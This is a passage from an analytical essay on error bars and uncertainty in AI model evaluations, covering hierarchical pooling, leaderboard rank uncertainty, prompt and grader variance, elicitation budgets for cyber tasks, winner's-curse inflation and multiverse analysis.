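With so few questions, testers can also draw on results from related tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, does this with a Bayesian model that groups repeated runs by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain, such as coding or reasoning. The model treats the members of each level as draws from a common distribution and estimates all the levels together.

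The result is partial pooling, the same shrinkage towards an average that appeared in Gelman's list of definitions. As a simplified example, suppose success rates across programming languages average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model repairs ten out of ten faults in one language. The variance between languages is 0.01, and the variance of an average over ten faults is about 0.21/10, or 0.021. The language's own result therefore gets a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.021), or 32%, and the overall average gets the rest, so the estimate for that language is about 80%. If the model had repaired 200 out of 200 faults, the language's own result would have had a weight of 90%, and the estimate would have been 97%.

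Luettgau and colleagues applied the framework to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions would be about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates a different quantity, in which each domain counts equally regardless of its number of questions, and so places overall performance midway between the two domains.

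With samples this large, partial pooling makes little difference to the individual domains. The ordinary 95% interval for the coding score runs from 44% to 50%, and Luettgau and colleagues' interval runs from 44% to 49%. They describe the ordinary standard errors as much narrower than their own intervals and warn of overconfidence, but they are comparing one standard error with a 95% interval. Their framework is more useful for agent benchmarks such as GAIA, where they had ten runs per task at each setting and used a version of the model that allows for runs that vary more than expected.

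Borrowing depends on how alike the tasks are, which is hard to estimate from only a few groups. With only two domains, the estimate of how much domains differ depends heavily on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors on performance so that the results alone determine the error bar. Luettgau and colleagues think a flat prior is often unreasonable, because testers usually have some idea of how a model will do. They recommend mildly informative priors that others can inspect and criticise.

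### Which ranks to believe

Treating questions as a sample can leave close rankings on a leaderboard uncertain. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, with at least five tries at each. One reanalysis of the public results resampled whole tasks, keeping all the tries at a task together. Of 25 pairs of agents with neighbouring ranks, 24 had scores too close to tell apart. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%, and changing the harness shifted some models' scores by more than that range. Treating all 52,104 tries as independent would have halved the width of the confidence intervals.

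This result covers only neighbours on the leaderboard, which are hard to separate because ranking places agents with similar scores together. Across all 325 possible pairs, the tasks failed to separate only 23%. The leaderboard could distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but it couldn't support the exact order. Failing to separate two agents also doesn't show that they are equally good, since more tasks might separate them.

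Other leaderboards have the same problem. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong et al., 2026) sorted the top ten agents on each of three leaderboards into tiers and found at most two distinct tiers on any of them. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers in September 2024, but the current top ten span 3.6 points and form a single tier.

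Published margins of error don't always cover the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* reports results for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a margin for run-to-run variation. That margin is appropriate for a claim about those 66 tasks, but a buyer choosing an agent for other work needs a wider one.

### The population behind the interval

Miller's argument assumes that questions are drawn at random, but benchmark makers seldom draw them that way. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling of questions, including 7.0% that used only random sampling. The makers of 12.3% took all their questions from data that were easy to get, and the makers of another 27.0% took some of them that way.

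Convenient questions can differ from the rest in ways that affect the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them would not predict its performance on similar problems with large numbers. In the coding evaluation, the testers may have preferred faults with clear reports because those are easier to grade. If clear reports also make faults easier to repair, 70% is too high an estimate for software faults in general. Collecting 20,000 faults in the same way would cut the standard error to 0.3 points but would not reduce this bias.

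A standard error measures only the variation from random sampling, so it can't reveal this kind of bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that testers can't detect it from the graded answers alone either. It recommends a probability sample, in which every question has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A tester who can run only part of a large benchmark can easily draw one. The interval then covers the rest of that benchmark, although its makers may still have chosen the questions by convenience.

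Even once the data are settled, the analyst still has to choose which population the questions represent. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined a composite score built from several benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions divided into subjects. MMLU typically contributed 9.0% of the composite's variance when the analysis resampled individual questions, but it contributed 86.7% when the analysis resampled whole subjects. Resampling questions shows how the score could vary with new questions in the same subjects, while resampling subjects shows how it could vary if the test had covered different subjects.

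### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that the population need not exist as a list. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treat tasks as draws from the process by which a benchmark's makers construct and grade them. For the coding agent, the population would be all the faults that the same team could have collected from similar programs under the same rules. This population resembles the universe of acceptable observations in generalizability theory. Hardy and colleagues accept that generalising to new tasks of the benchmark's kind does not show that the benchmark represents real-world use.

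*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) goes further and treats the tasks already on a leaderboard as a good approximation of the whole population of tasks. It then resamples them to give each model a range of possible ranks. This is reasonable if the population is limited to tasks made in the same way, but the critics dispute that a leaderboard's tasks represent a wider population.

The construction process can also change. According to its release notes, Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed saturated tasks, the ones that no longer separate good agents from better ones. An interval computed from version 2.0 applies to tasks produced by the same process, so it doesn't extend to a later version that drops tasks because agents have mastered them.

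A more modest defence doesn't depend on the exact population. Readers will take a coding score as evidence about other faults, whatever the testers intended. For that purpose, 0.8 points is too small, because it leaves out the luck of which faults the testers picked. The figure of 2.8 points includes that luck but not any bias in how they picked, so testers can report it as a minimum. This defence seems right, provided the testers also say where the questions came from.

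Even for questions made in the same way, the interval applies only with the same prompt, harness and judge. Hardy and colleagues estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably agent leaderboards would rank the underlying models if testers changed both the tasks and the harnesses. Because each benchmark had used only two or three harnesses, even unlimited similar tasks would have raised that reliability by less than 0.1.

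## Treating prompts, graders and settings as samples too

The coding agent's standard error of 2.8 points accounts for which faults the testers happened to collect, but not for their choice of prompt and judge. Another team would probably have worded the instructions differently and picked another judge, and most readers of the score would have found those choices just as acceptable. On a third view, the error bar should also cover the variation from these choices, because testers who use one of many acceptable prompts have drawn a sample of one, even if they didn't think of it as sampling.

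### The Total Evaluation Error model

Messing (2026) developed this view in detail in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and named the result Total Evaluation Error. In this model, each score is the sum of an overall average, one adjustment for each component of the setup, one for each interaction between two components, and a residual.

Messing applies the model to one stage at a time, either the answering or the grading. When judges grade the coding agent's repairs, the terms are:

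| Term | What it covers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Some repairs deserve a higher score than others | Random |
| Prompt | One wording of the grading instructions lowers every score | Random |
| Temperature | Scores are lower across the board at one temperature | Fixed |
| Grader | One judge is stricter than another on every repair | Fixed |
| Question × prompt | A wording that mentions style lowers the score of untidy repairs only | Random |
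| Question × temperature | A borderline repair does better at one temperature than another | Random |
| Prompt × temperature | A wording matters more at one temperature | Random |
| Question × grader | Two judges pass equally many repairs, but different ones | Random |
| Prompt × grader | A wording makes one judge stricter and leaves the other unchanged | Random |
| Residual | The same judge, with the same settings, scores the same repair differently on a second try | Random |

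For the answering stage, the model under test replaces the grader in the table, and the prompt is the one that model receives.

Because the grader and temperature are fixed, the target quantity is the average score with this grader at this temperature, over all the questions and prompts that testers might have drawn. If the grader is strict, that strictness is part of the target and doesn't count as error. Messing fixes temperature because models behave qualitatively differently at different temperatures, so it is implausible to treat the levels as exchangeable. For fixed components, Messing reports how much the average score varies across the levels tested, which depends on the levels the researcher chose.

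From the variance components, testers can project the error of any design. With Q questions, V prompts, and K runs of each question under each prompt, and with each name standing for its variance component, the formula for one grader at one temperature is:

variance of the score = (question + question × temperature)/Q + (prompt + prompt × temperature)/V + (question × prompt)/(Q × V) + residual/(Q × V × K)

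Each component shrinks as the design makes more separate draws of it. If the prompt terms are zero, the formula reduces to the one for a sample of questions. Otherwise, only more prompts can reduce the second term, because it doesn't contain Q. To generalise over graders as well, testers add the grader component, divided by the number of graders, and its interactions.

### A pilot, then a projection

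Generalizability theory has two steps, the G-study (for "generalizability") and the D-study (for "decision"). *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied the theory to human and AI markers of a Chinese language exam.

The G-study is a pilot that estimates the variance components. Testers run every question with every prompt to separate a prompt's overall effect from its interaction with particular questions. They also need to repeat each combination, because Stanford AIMS Lab notes that with a single run, a lucky pass looks the same as a real interaction. Messing suggests at least 30 questions, three prompts and five runs of each combination, for a total of at least 450 runs.

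In the D-study, testers put those estimates into the projection formula and compare designs they haven't run. For the coding agent, the side experiments already supplied the components: a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts and 4 across judges. The questions and runs contribute (0.15 + 0.06/5)/200, which is 8.1 in squared percentage points. If the testers ignore interactions, then with V prompts and G graders:

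standard error = √(8.1 + 9/V + 16/G)

| Faults | Prompts | Graders | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 3 | 2.8 |

The original design therefore supports a 95% interval of about 59% to 81%, twice as wide as the interval for new questions alone. Adding questions would never bring the design's standard error below √(9 + 16), or 5.0 points. Two extra judges improve precision more than 1,800 extra faults do. Using five prompts doesn't require more runs, because the testers can give each of a fault's five runs a different prompt.

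These figures apply to claims about the level of a score, such as "the agent repairs at least 60% of such faults". Without interactions, prompts and judges shift both models' scores equally, so their effects cancel out in a comparison. The standard error of the 3-point gap between the two coding models therefore stays at 2.1 points, regardless of how many prompts and judges the testers used.

The interactions with the model under test don't cancel. A judge may favour one model's style, for example. Messing's method has no term for this, because it handles answering and grading separately. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, built a study around it. Nine AI judges scored the answers of 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Anand measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between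 systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, it can't exceed:

system variance / (system variance + system × judge variance)

On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, this ceiling was 0.60. The conventional standard is 0.8, and reaching it with 30 questions would take 25 judges. But Anand had deliberately included a weak judge, an outdated one, and one that ran the same model as another judge, served by a different route. Any set of judges has a ceiling, though with only the six current judges it rose to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell to five.

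### Coverage that falls as questions are added

If an error bar ignores the variation between prompts and graders, adding questions can make it less trustworthy. Messing simulated an evaluation with three judges, three temperatures and a population of prompts, and measured how often 95% intervals contained the overall average. The simplest analysis used one randomly chosen prompt, judge and temperature, and calculated its interval only from the variation between questions. Its intervals contained the overall average 45% of the time with 20 questions and 5% of the time with 2,000. The extra questions narrowed the interval around that configuration's average, which was usually some distance from the overall average.

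Averaging over three prompts and modelling them as random raised coverage to about 52%. Adding all three judges raised it to 84%, and adding all three temperatures brought it to the nominal 95%. Messing made the three sources equally large to make each step visible, so the 5% demonstrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for real evaluations.

The simulation also departs from Messing's main model by treating graders and temperatures as random. The analysis with 52% coverage used several prompts with one grader at one temperature, which is the design the main model describes. Its coverage was low because the simulation compared its intervals with the average over all graders and temperatures. If the target were the average for the chosen grader and temperature, their effects would not count as errors. The simplest analysis would still fail. By the simulation's figures, its coverage would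 fall from roughly 65% with 20 questions to 8% with 2,000 because of prompts alone.

The case for treating prompts as random doesn't depend on the case for treating graders as random. A laboratory that always uses the same judge, and reports the scores as that judge's, has no reason to include grader variance. It should include that variance if it expects readers to take the score as one any competent judge would have given. Temperature is harder to justify treating as random, because somebody chose the settings 0, 0.7 and 1, and it's difficult to say what they are a sample of. Reporting the score at each temperature seems more informative than averaging the scores.

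Messing repeated the exercise with real judges on 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three AI judges scored every contest under five prompts, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the truth. Intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 contests, but their coverage dropped to 78% with 2,000. Coverage for the full model's intervals stayed at or above 95%.

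Those wider intervals were too wide for this target, the average over the same 15 combinations, because they allow for new prompts and judges. Messing notes that an interval for that average would hold the prompts and judges fixed and resample only the contests. The experiment is good evidence against relying on one configuration, but it doesn't test whether the wider interval has the right coverage for new judges, because no new judges took part.

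### Small components in the MMLU experiment

MMLU has an answer key, so Messing could study prompts without any disagreement between graders. The current design crosses 200 questions with four prompts, three temperatures and three models, and runs each combination eight times. The May 2026 version also had a fifth prompt, which brought the total to 72,000 runs, and its results show how best to allocate a fixed budget.

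Messing compared three ways to spend the budget. The first used a single prompt and ran every question three times. The second used a single prompt and a single run, which left money for more questions. The third followed the projection formula, adding questions until the pool of 200 ran out and then adding prompts. At large budgets, the third had half the typical error of the first. Its 95% intervals covered the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the first. The third method's intervals were therefore wider than necessary, though that is better than covering too little.

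Using only one prompt can add a large error to a model's score even when prompts explain little of the variance of a single answer, because averaging over questions doesn't shrink that error. In the variance components from May, differences between questions made up 43.4% of the variance of a single answer, while prompts made up 0.5% and the interaction of prompts with models another 1.5%. Messing called prompt sensitivity negligible. But for one model's score on 200 questions with one prompt, the two prompt components amount to a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, and everything else to about 2.4. This fits Messing's finding that the ordinary standard error on MMLU was 57% smaller than the full one.

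But the full standard error wasn't clearly better for every model. When Messing checked single configurations against each model's average over all configurations, the ordinary intervals and the much wider ones both had 93% coverage. Two of the three models were hardly sensitive to the prompt. The analysis estimated one prompt effect for all three, so the intervals for those two were wider than necessary.

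### A different setting for every question

Running a whole benchmark under many prompts takes a lot of compute. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed changing the settings from question to question instead. Each question gets its own random draw of worked examples, task description, prompt format and labels for the answer options. Testers run the benchmark a few times this way and average the results.

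Using the same prompt for every question makes the whole benchmark one cluster, like a set of questions about a single reading passage. When each question gets its own randomly drawn prompt, some prompts help the model and others hurt it, so their effects mostly cancel within a single run. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, randomizing prompts this way lowered the correlation between questions from 0.46 to 0.12 but hardly changed the variance of individual questions.

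Randomizing every setting separately for each question brought the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points in about three runs of the benchmark, while the earlier method of changing one setting between runs needed 6.5. Part of the saving comes from varying several settings at once, which also helped when all the questions in a run used the same settings. On four benchmarks, a measure of how easily two models swap places in the ranking fell by 12% to 32% when every setting was randomized by question.

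Li, Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two leading models of the time, with eight sets of worked examples on each of three benchmarks. The best and worst sets differed by up to 12 points, and every best-to-worst difference was statistically significant. However, they picked the best and worst of eight results before testing the difference, which weakens this evidence because chance alone would make some of those gaps look significant.

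For the coding agent, using a new prompt for every fault would reduce the prompt's contribution from 9 to 9/200. With one judge, the standard error would fall from 5.8 to 4.9 points without any extra runs. The ordinary formula for new questions would also cover the prompts, because each fault would have its own randomly drawn prompt. This works only if the testers have plenty of prompts. If they shuffle five wordings among the 200 faults, the prompt's contribution would fall only to about 9/5, since the average still depends on those five. The same limit applies to graders, and new graders are much harder to produce than new wordings.

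### What three graders can tell a tester

The projection requires an estimate of how much graders differ, and three graders are too few to estimate that well. Suppose the coding testers' standard deviation of 4 points came from three judges. If judges' effects follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.1 to 25 points. With 20 judges, it would run from 3.0 to 5.8. Adding questions doesn't help, because it only measures the same three judges more precisely.

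The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because it is meant for cases where the tester knows the variance. When the tester estimates the variance from three graders, the correct multiplier for the graders' part of the error is 4.3.

Messing recommends using at least three prompts, partly because simulations with that many gave estimates of the prompt variance that were off by less than 4% on average. But an estimate can be right on average and still be far off in most individual pilots. Messing also warns that fitting software often returns a variance of exactly zero when the true value is small. A tester who accepts that zero gets the same interval as if they had ignored variation between prompts.

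One reply is to measure the uncertainty with a parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many data sets with new imaginary prompts and graders, and refits it to each. The spread of the new estimates shows how uncertain the original was. Messing did this 200 times for a study in which judges rated the political leaning of 150 answers from 1 to 5. The interval for the prompt variance ran from 0 to 0.018. The question variance was much larger, at 0.88, but averaging over 150 questions reduces it to 0.006. With one prompt, the data were therefore consistent with a prompt error that had three times the variance of the error from the questions.

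However, the bootstrap inherits any errors in the first fit. If the true standard deviation across judges is 4 points, three randomly chosen judges will have a sample standard deviation of 1 point or less about 6% of the time. The fitted model will then simulate judges who nearly agree, and the choice of judges will appear to have little effect on the results.

A Bayesian analysis can handle this better. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of AI measurements with three kinds of prompt, computes reliability from the whole range of plausible values for each variance component instead of a single estimate. With three graders, that range depends heavily on the prior. Testers can at least base the prior on earlier evaluations that used more graders, much as Qiu took the correlation within sources from earlier models' results.

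Defenders can also point out that comparisons between systems depend on a different component, which is how far judges favour particular systems. Anand had only nine judges but could estimate this component from 378 pairs of system and judge. As a result, the smallest difference between systems that the study could detect was uncertain by only about 7% either way. This helps leaderboards more than it helps a tester checking a single model against a safety threshold.

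The projection is also more reliable as a guide to spending than as an error bar. In Messing's study of political ratings, a $16 pilot ranked the main sources of variance in the same order as the $75 full study, but it understated the variance of the final score by 25.5%. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so some agreement was expected. For a claim about graders in general, a rough estimate of grader variance is still better than leaving the grader out of the error bar, which assumes that variance is zero.

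### Which prompts and graders belong to the population

Messing requires the prompts to be exchangeable. They must set the same task, require the same form of answer and the same kind of reasoning, and differ only in wording and sentence structure. Testers often have a language model write the prompts, but these paraphrases may resemble one another more than prompts written by different people, and so understate the real variation. Messing suggests including the benchmark's original prompt and treating the measured variation as a lower bound. Formatting can matter far more than paraphrasing. Messing cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which format changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points.

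The share of a score's variance that comes from prompts can depend heavily on which prompts the population includes. Messing dropped one prompt from the MMLU experiment because it broke the rule about the form of the answer. It didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many of their responses were cut off as a result. If those responses had been counted as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance of the score. Excluding the prompt is reasonable if the population consists of prompts that a careful tester would use, but it would be a mistake if the claim were about ordinary users, who often leave out instructions.

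*Knowledge without Wisdom* defines the population of prompts more broadly than Messing does. It treats a plain prompt, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates the use of retrieved documents as three draws from the strategies people commonly use. Under Messing's rule, these couldn't belong to one population, because they call for different kinds of reasoning. Either choice can be sensible, but the resulting error bars measure different things. Defenders of treating prompts as samples can fairly reply that test questions weren't drawn at random from a defined population either, and that stating a population is better than stating none. Testers can also make the prompts more like a random sample by asking a dozen people to write the instructions independently.

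Graders may differ too much for their average to be meaningful. In one of Messing's experiments, three models judged which of two answers leaned further in a given political direction. Depending on the prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku picked the first answer 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. The overall average was 34%. Intervals from a single configuration contained that average only 24% of the time with the ordinary formula and 31% with the full one. Messing left the experiment out of the comparison of error bars and concluded that the scoring method needed to be fixed.

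## Choosing the setup that brings out the strongest performance

An average over acceptable prompts describes how a model does with an ordinary prompt. That is of limited use to a government that wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network, because a skilled attacker would look for the prompt, tools and harness that work best. Evaluators who test for such abilities often search for the setup that brings out the strongest performance, instead of standardising the setup or averaging over several. They call this search elicitation.

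The target is then the best score that any credible setup could produce within a stated budget. Testers can try only some setups, so a finished evaluation gives a lower bound on that score. If the model repairs 78% of software faults in the best setup they find, then, leaving chance aside, it can repair at least 78%, but a better harness might raise the figure to 85%.

### Matching the harness to the claim

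The OpenAI playbook recommends shared harnesses for comparisons, but maximum elicitation for claims about what a model can do. Maximum elicitation means searching for the strongest credible performance within a defined budget. Testers should use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, and explain why that setup is a fair stand-in. Tests of safeguards should likewise match the strongest credible attacker.

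OpenAI thinks a custom harness for every task and system would be ideal but impractical. At a minimum, it asks outside testers to run its models in Codex, its coding-agent software, rather than only in a stripped-down interface.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long task eventually exceeds that limit. Some harnesses handle this with compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. In one of OpenAI's examples, its earlier model GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction.

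### Larger budgets on cyber tasks

The budget can matter as much as the harness. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) improved performance on a simulated network by up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

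*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular, an AI security company. About 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, which many attackers could afford.

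A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a small budget can also understate the rate of progress.

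Other subjects respond differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow on several benchmarks. The average gains over the usual budget (the upper end, where practice varies) were:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
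|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains in software engineering partly reflect the large budgets that testers already use there.

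McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit answers repeatedly, and on pass-or-fail tasks they counted a run as a success if any answer was correct. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Whether a setup with feedback is credible depends on the use. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone who asks a model an unsolved research question often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

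### When the score keeps rising

Testers often raise the budget until the score levels off and report that score. METR (2026) points out that this figure is undefined if the score never levels off. Testers can instead fix a target score and report the budget the model needs to reach it.

Irregular proposes a similar measure, cost per success, which divides the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If an agent succeeds in one run out of ten and each run costs $10, a success costs $100. A 10% success rate may therefore be high enough for an attacker with a few hundred dollars. AISI suggests computing this cost at several token budgets, because it should fall as larger budgets let the agent solve harder tasks, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway.

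AISI doesn't always use the largest budget, however. For its regular estimates of time horizons on short cyber tasks, it has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It accepts that the estimates understate what models can do, because it wants figures it can compare across models.

### The best of ten scores

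When testers search for the best setup, the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose they try ten setups that are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The expected maximum of ten draws from a standard bell curve is 1.54, so the best score will on average be about 1.54 × 3, or 4.6 points, too high by chance alone.

In the invented coding evaluation, the 3 points were instead the standard deviation of real differences between prompts. If the testers could measure each prompt exactly, the best of ten would beat the average prompt by about 4.6 points, and anyone who used it on those faults would get the same gain. The best prompt's score is evidence of what the model can do, but it would be misleading to report it as the model's typical performance.

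Real searches find a mixture of luck and improvement. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for separating the two. If s is the standard deviation of the real differences between candidates, and e is the standard deviation of the noise in each candidate's score, then the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is:

s² / (s² + e²)

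For the coding agent, s is 3 points and e depends on how thoroughly the testers try each prompt. If a prompt helps or hurts equally on every fault, the best of ten prompts would have these average leads, in points:

| Test of each prompt | Noise (e) | Apparent lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 faults, one run each | 3.9 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 200 faults, five runs each | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

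Hu and Tang also studied searches that reuse the same questions many times. In each round, a small language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the search kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the search compared versions on 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Such a score isn't a safe lower bound on the model's best performance, because it can exceed what the best possible setup would achieve on new questions.

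### Which components testers may search over

Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations and reports the best score. The reported score was, on average, 0.26 points too high on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences between judges accounted for 73% of the variation that the developer could exploit. Averaging over five prompts and three judges reduced the inflation by 46%.

Elicitors have a reason to leave the grader out of their search for the strongest setup. A user can adopt a better prompt, harness or set of tools, so gains from these count as part of what the model can do. A more lenient grader raises the score without making the model more capable.

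The top place on a leaderboard also tends to go to a model that was lucky with the questions, even if every developer submits only one score. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates that this luck raised the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points on 14 benchmarks. Correcting for it lowers the two leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than this correction.

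### The 27 Llama 4 variants

In the best-known case, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. According to Messing, Meta published only the highest-scoring variant. This is an inference, since Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' final scores. But the Llama 4 model that did so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

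Messing calculates that choosing the best of 27 variants inflates the score roughly 40% more than choosing the best of ten. The correct figure is about 30%, because the expected maximum of 27 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.00, compared with 1.54 for ten draws. With a standard error of 3 points, the inflation would rise from 4.6 points to 6.0.

To show that chance alone could help a developer, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the ratings didn't conflict. That is true, but a developer who can submit two copies and keep the higher rating still gains from differences within the margin of error.

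Arena estimated the effect at about 11 rating points for a developer who tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes, far less than Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested. It argued that the simulations assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. It also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is a real improvement, and that the luck disappears as new votes come in. This last argument holds only if the published rating gives the new votes enough weight. Under a September 2025 policy, Arena (then called LMArena) marks a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release.

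### Choosing on some questions and reporting on others

The same remedy works for any benchmark. Testers choose the setup on one set of questions and report its score on another, so that luck in the choice doesn't inflate the reported score. METR's separate development tasks serve this purpose. The coding testers could compare ten harnesses on 50 faults and run the winner on the other 150. Scoring the winner on only 150 faults would raise the standard error from 2.8 points to 3.3. If the winner then repaired 76% of them, a one-sided 95% interval would start at about 70.6%, which the testers could report as a lower bound on performance for faults of this kind.

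Fresh questions remove the bias, but a single estimate can still be far from the true gain. When Hu and Tang used 64 fresh questions to measure the gain from a search, the typical error was about 6 points.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, suggest replacing the maximum with a target that is easier to estimate. Their target is the system's average performance on new questions if someone repeated the whole search with the same budget and used whatever setup it returned. This depends on a search that testers can carry out, whereas the maximum also depends on setups that nobody has tried.

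Testing on fresh questions can also show that a search has found nothing generally useful. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites a harness after reading the results of earlier runs. They divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for improving the harness, ten for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On those 34 tasks, the new harness raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average score was 63.2% both before and after.

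When Wang and colleagues developed and tested the harness on the same tasks, the apparent gain from rewriting it could have come entirely from the extra attempts. Over five rounds of rewriting, the models solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 67.6% for a single try with the original harness. But five independent tries with the original harness solved 82.0%.

The held-out result is good evidence that this method doesn't produce a large general improvement, but with 34 tasks and two runs, it can't rule out a gain of a few points. Terminal-Bench may also leave little room for a better harness to raise scores, since a basic prompt and a command line are enough for most of the tasks that models can solve.

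Wang and colleagues found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 out of 100 when it could revise its harness separately for each game, compared with 43.3 when it used the same budget to improve its play with a fixed harness. These scores measure how well an agent can do when it has time to adapt to a particular game, not whether a harness it wrote for one game would help with another.

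## Testing the conclusion under every acceptable setup

The last of the five approaches is to list the acceptable setups before seeing any results, run the evaluation under every one, and report whether the conclusion holds throughout. A tester who tries ten setups would publish all ten results, not only the best score. Supporters of this approach doubt that setups can form a sample at all. Defining a population of whole setups is difficult, as it is for harnesses, so on this view testers have no basis for giving setups probabilities.

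The conclusion might be that model A beats model B, or that a model repairs at least 60% of the faults. If A leads B under every setup on the list, it also leads in any weighted average of those setups, so readers who disagree about which setups matter most can still agree that A is ahead. If B leads under even one setup, some choice of weights puts B ahead. Requiring A to lead under every setup is therefore the same as requiring it to lead on average for every possible set of probabilities over the list.

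### Multiverse analysis

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name in psychology. Steegen and colleagues reanalysed two studies of whether women's religious and political attitudes vary with their menstrual cycle and relationship status. The original researchers had to decide which days count as fertile, whom to class as single and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues listed other reasonable options, taken where possible from the same researchers' other papers. For religiosity in the first study, these options gave 120 ways to prepare the data. The published analysis found a statistically significant effect, but only seven of the 120 resulting datasets showed one.

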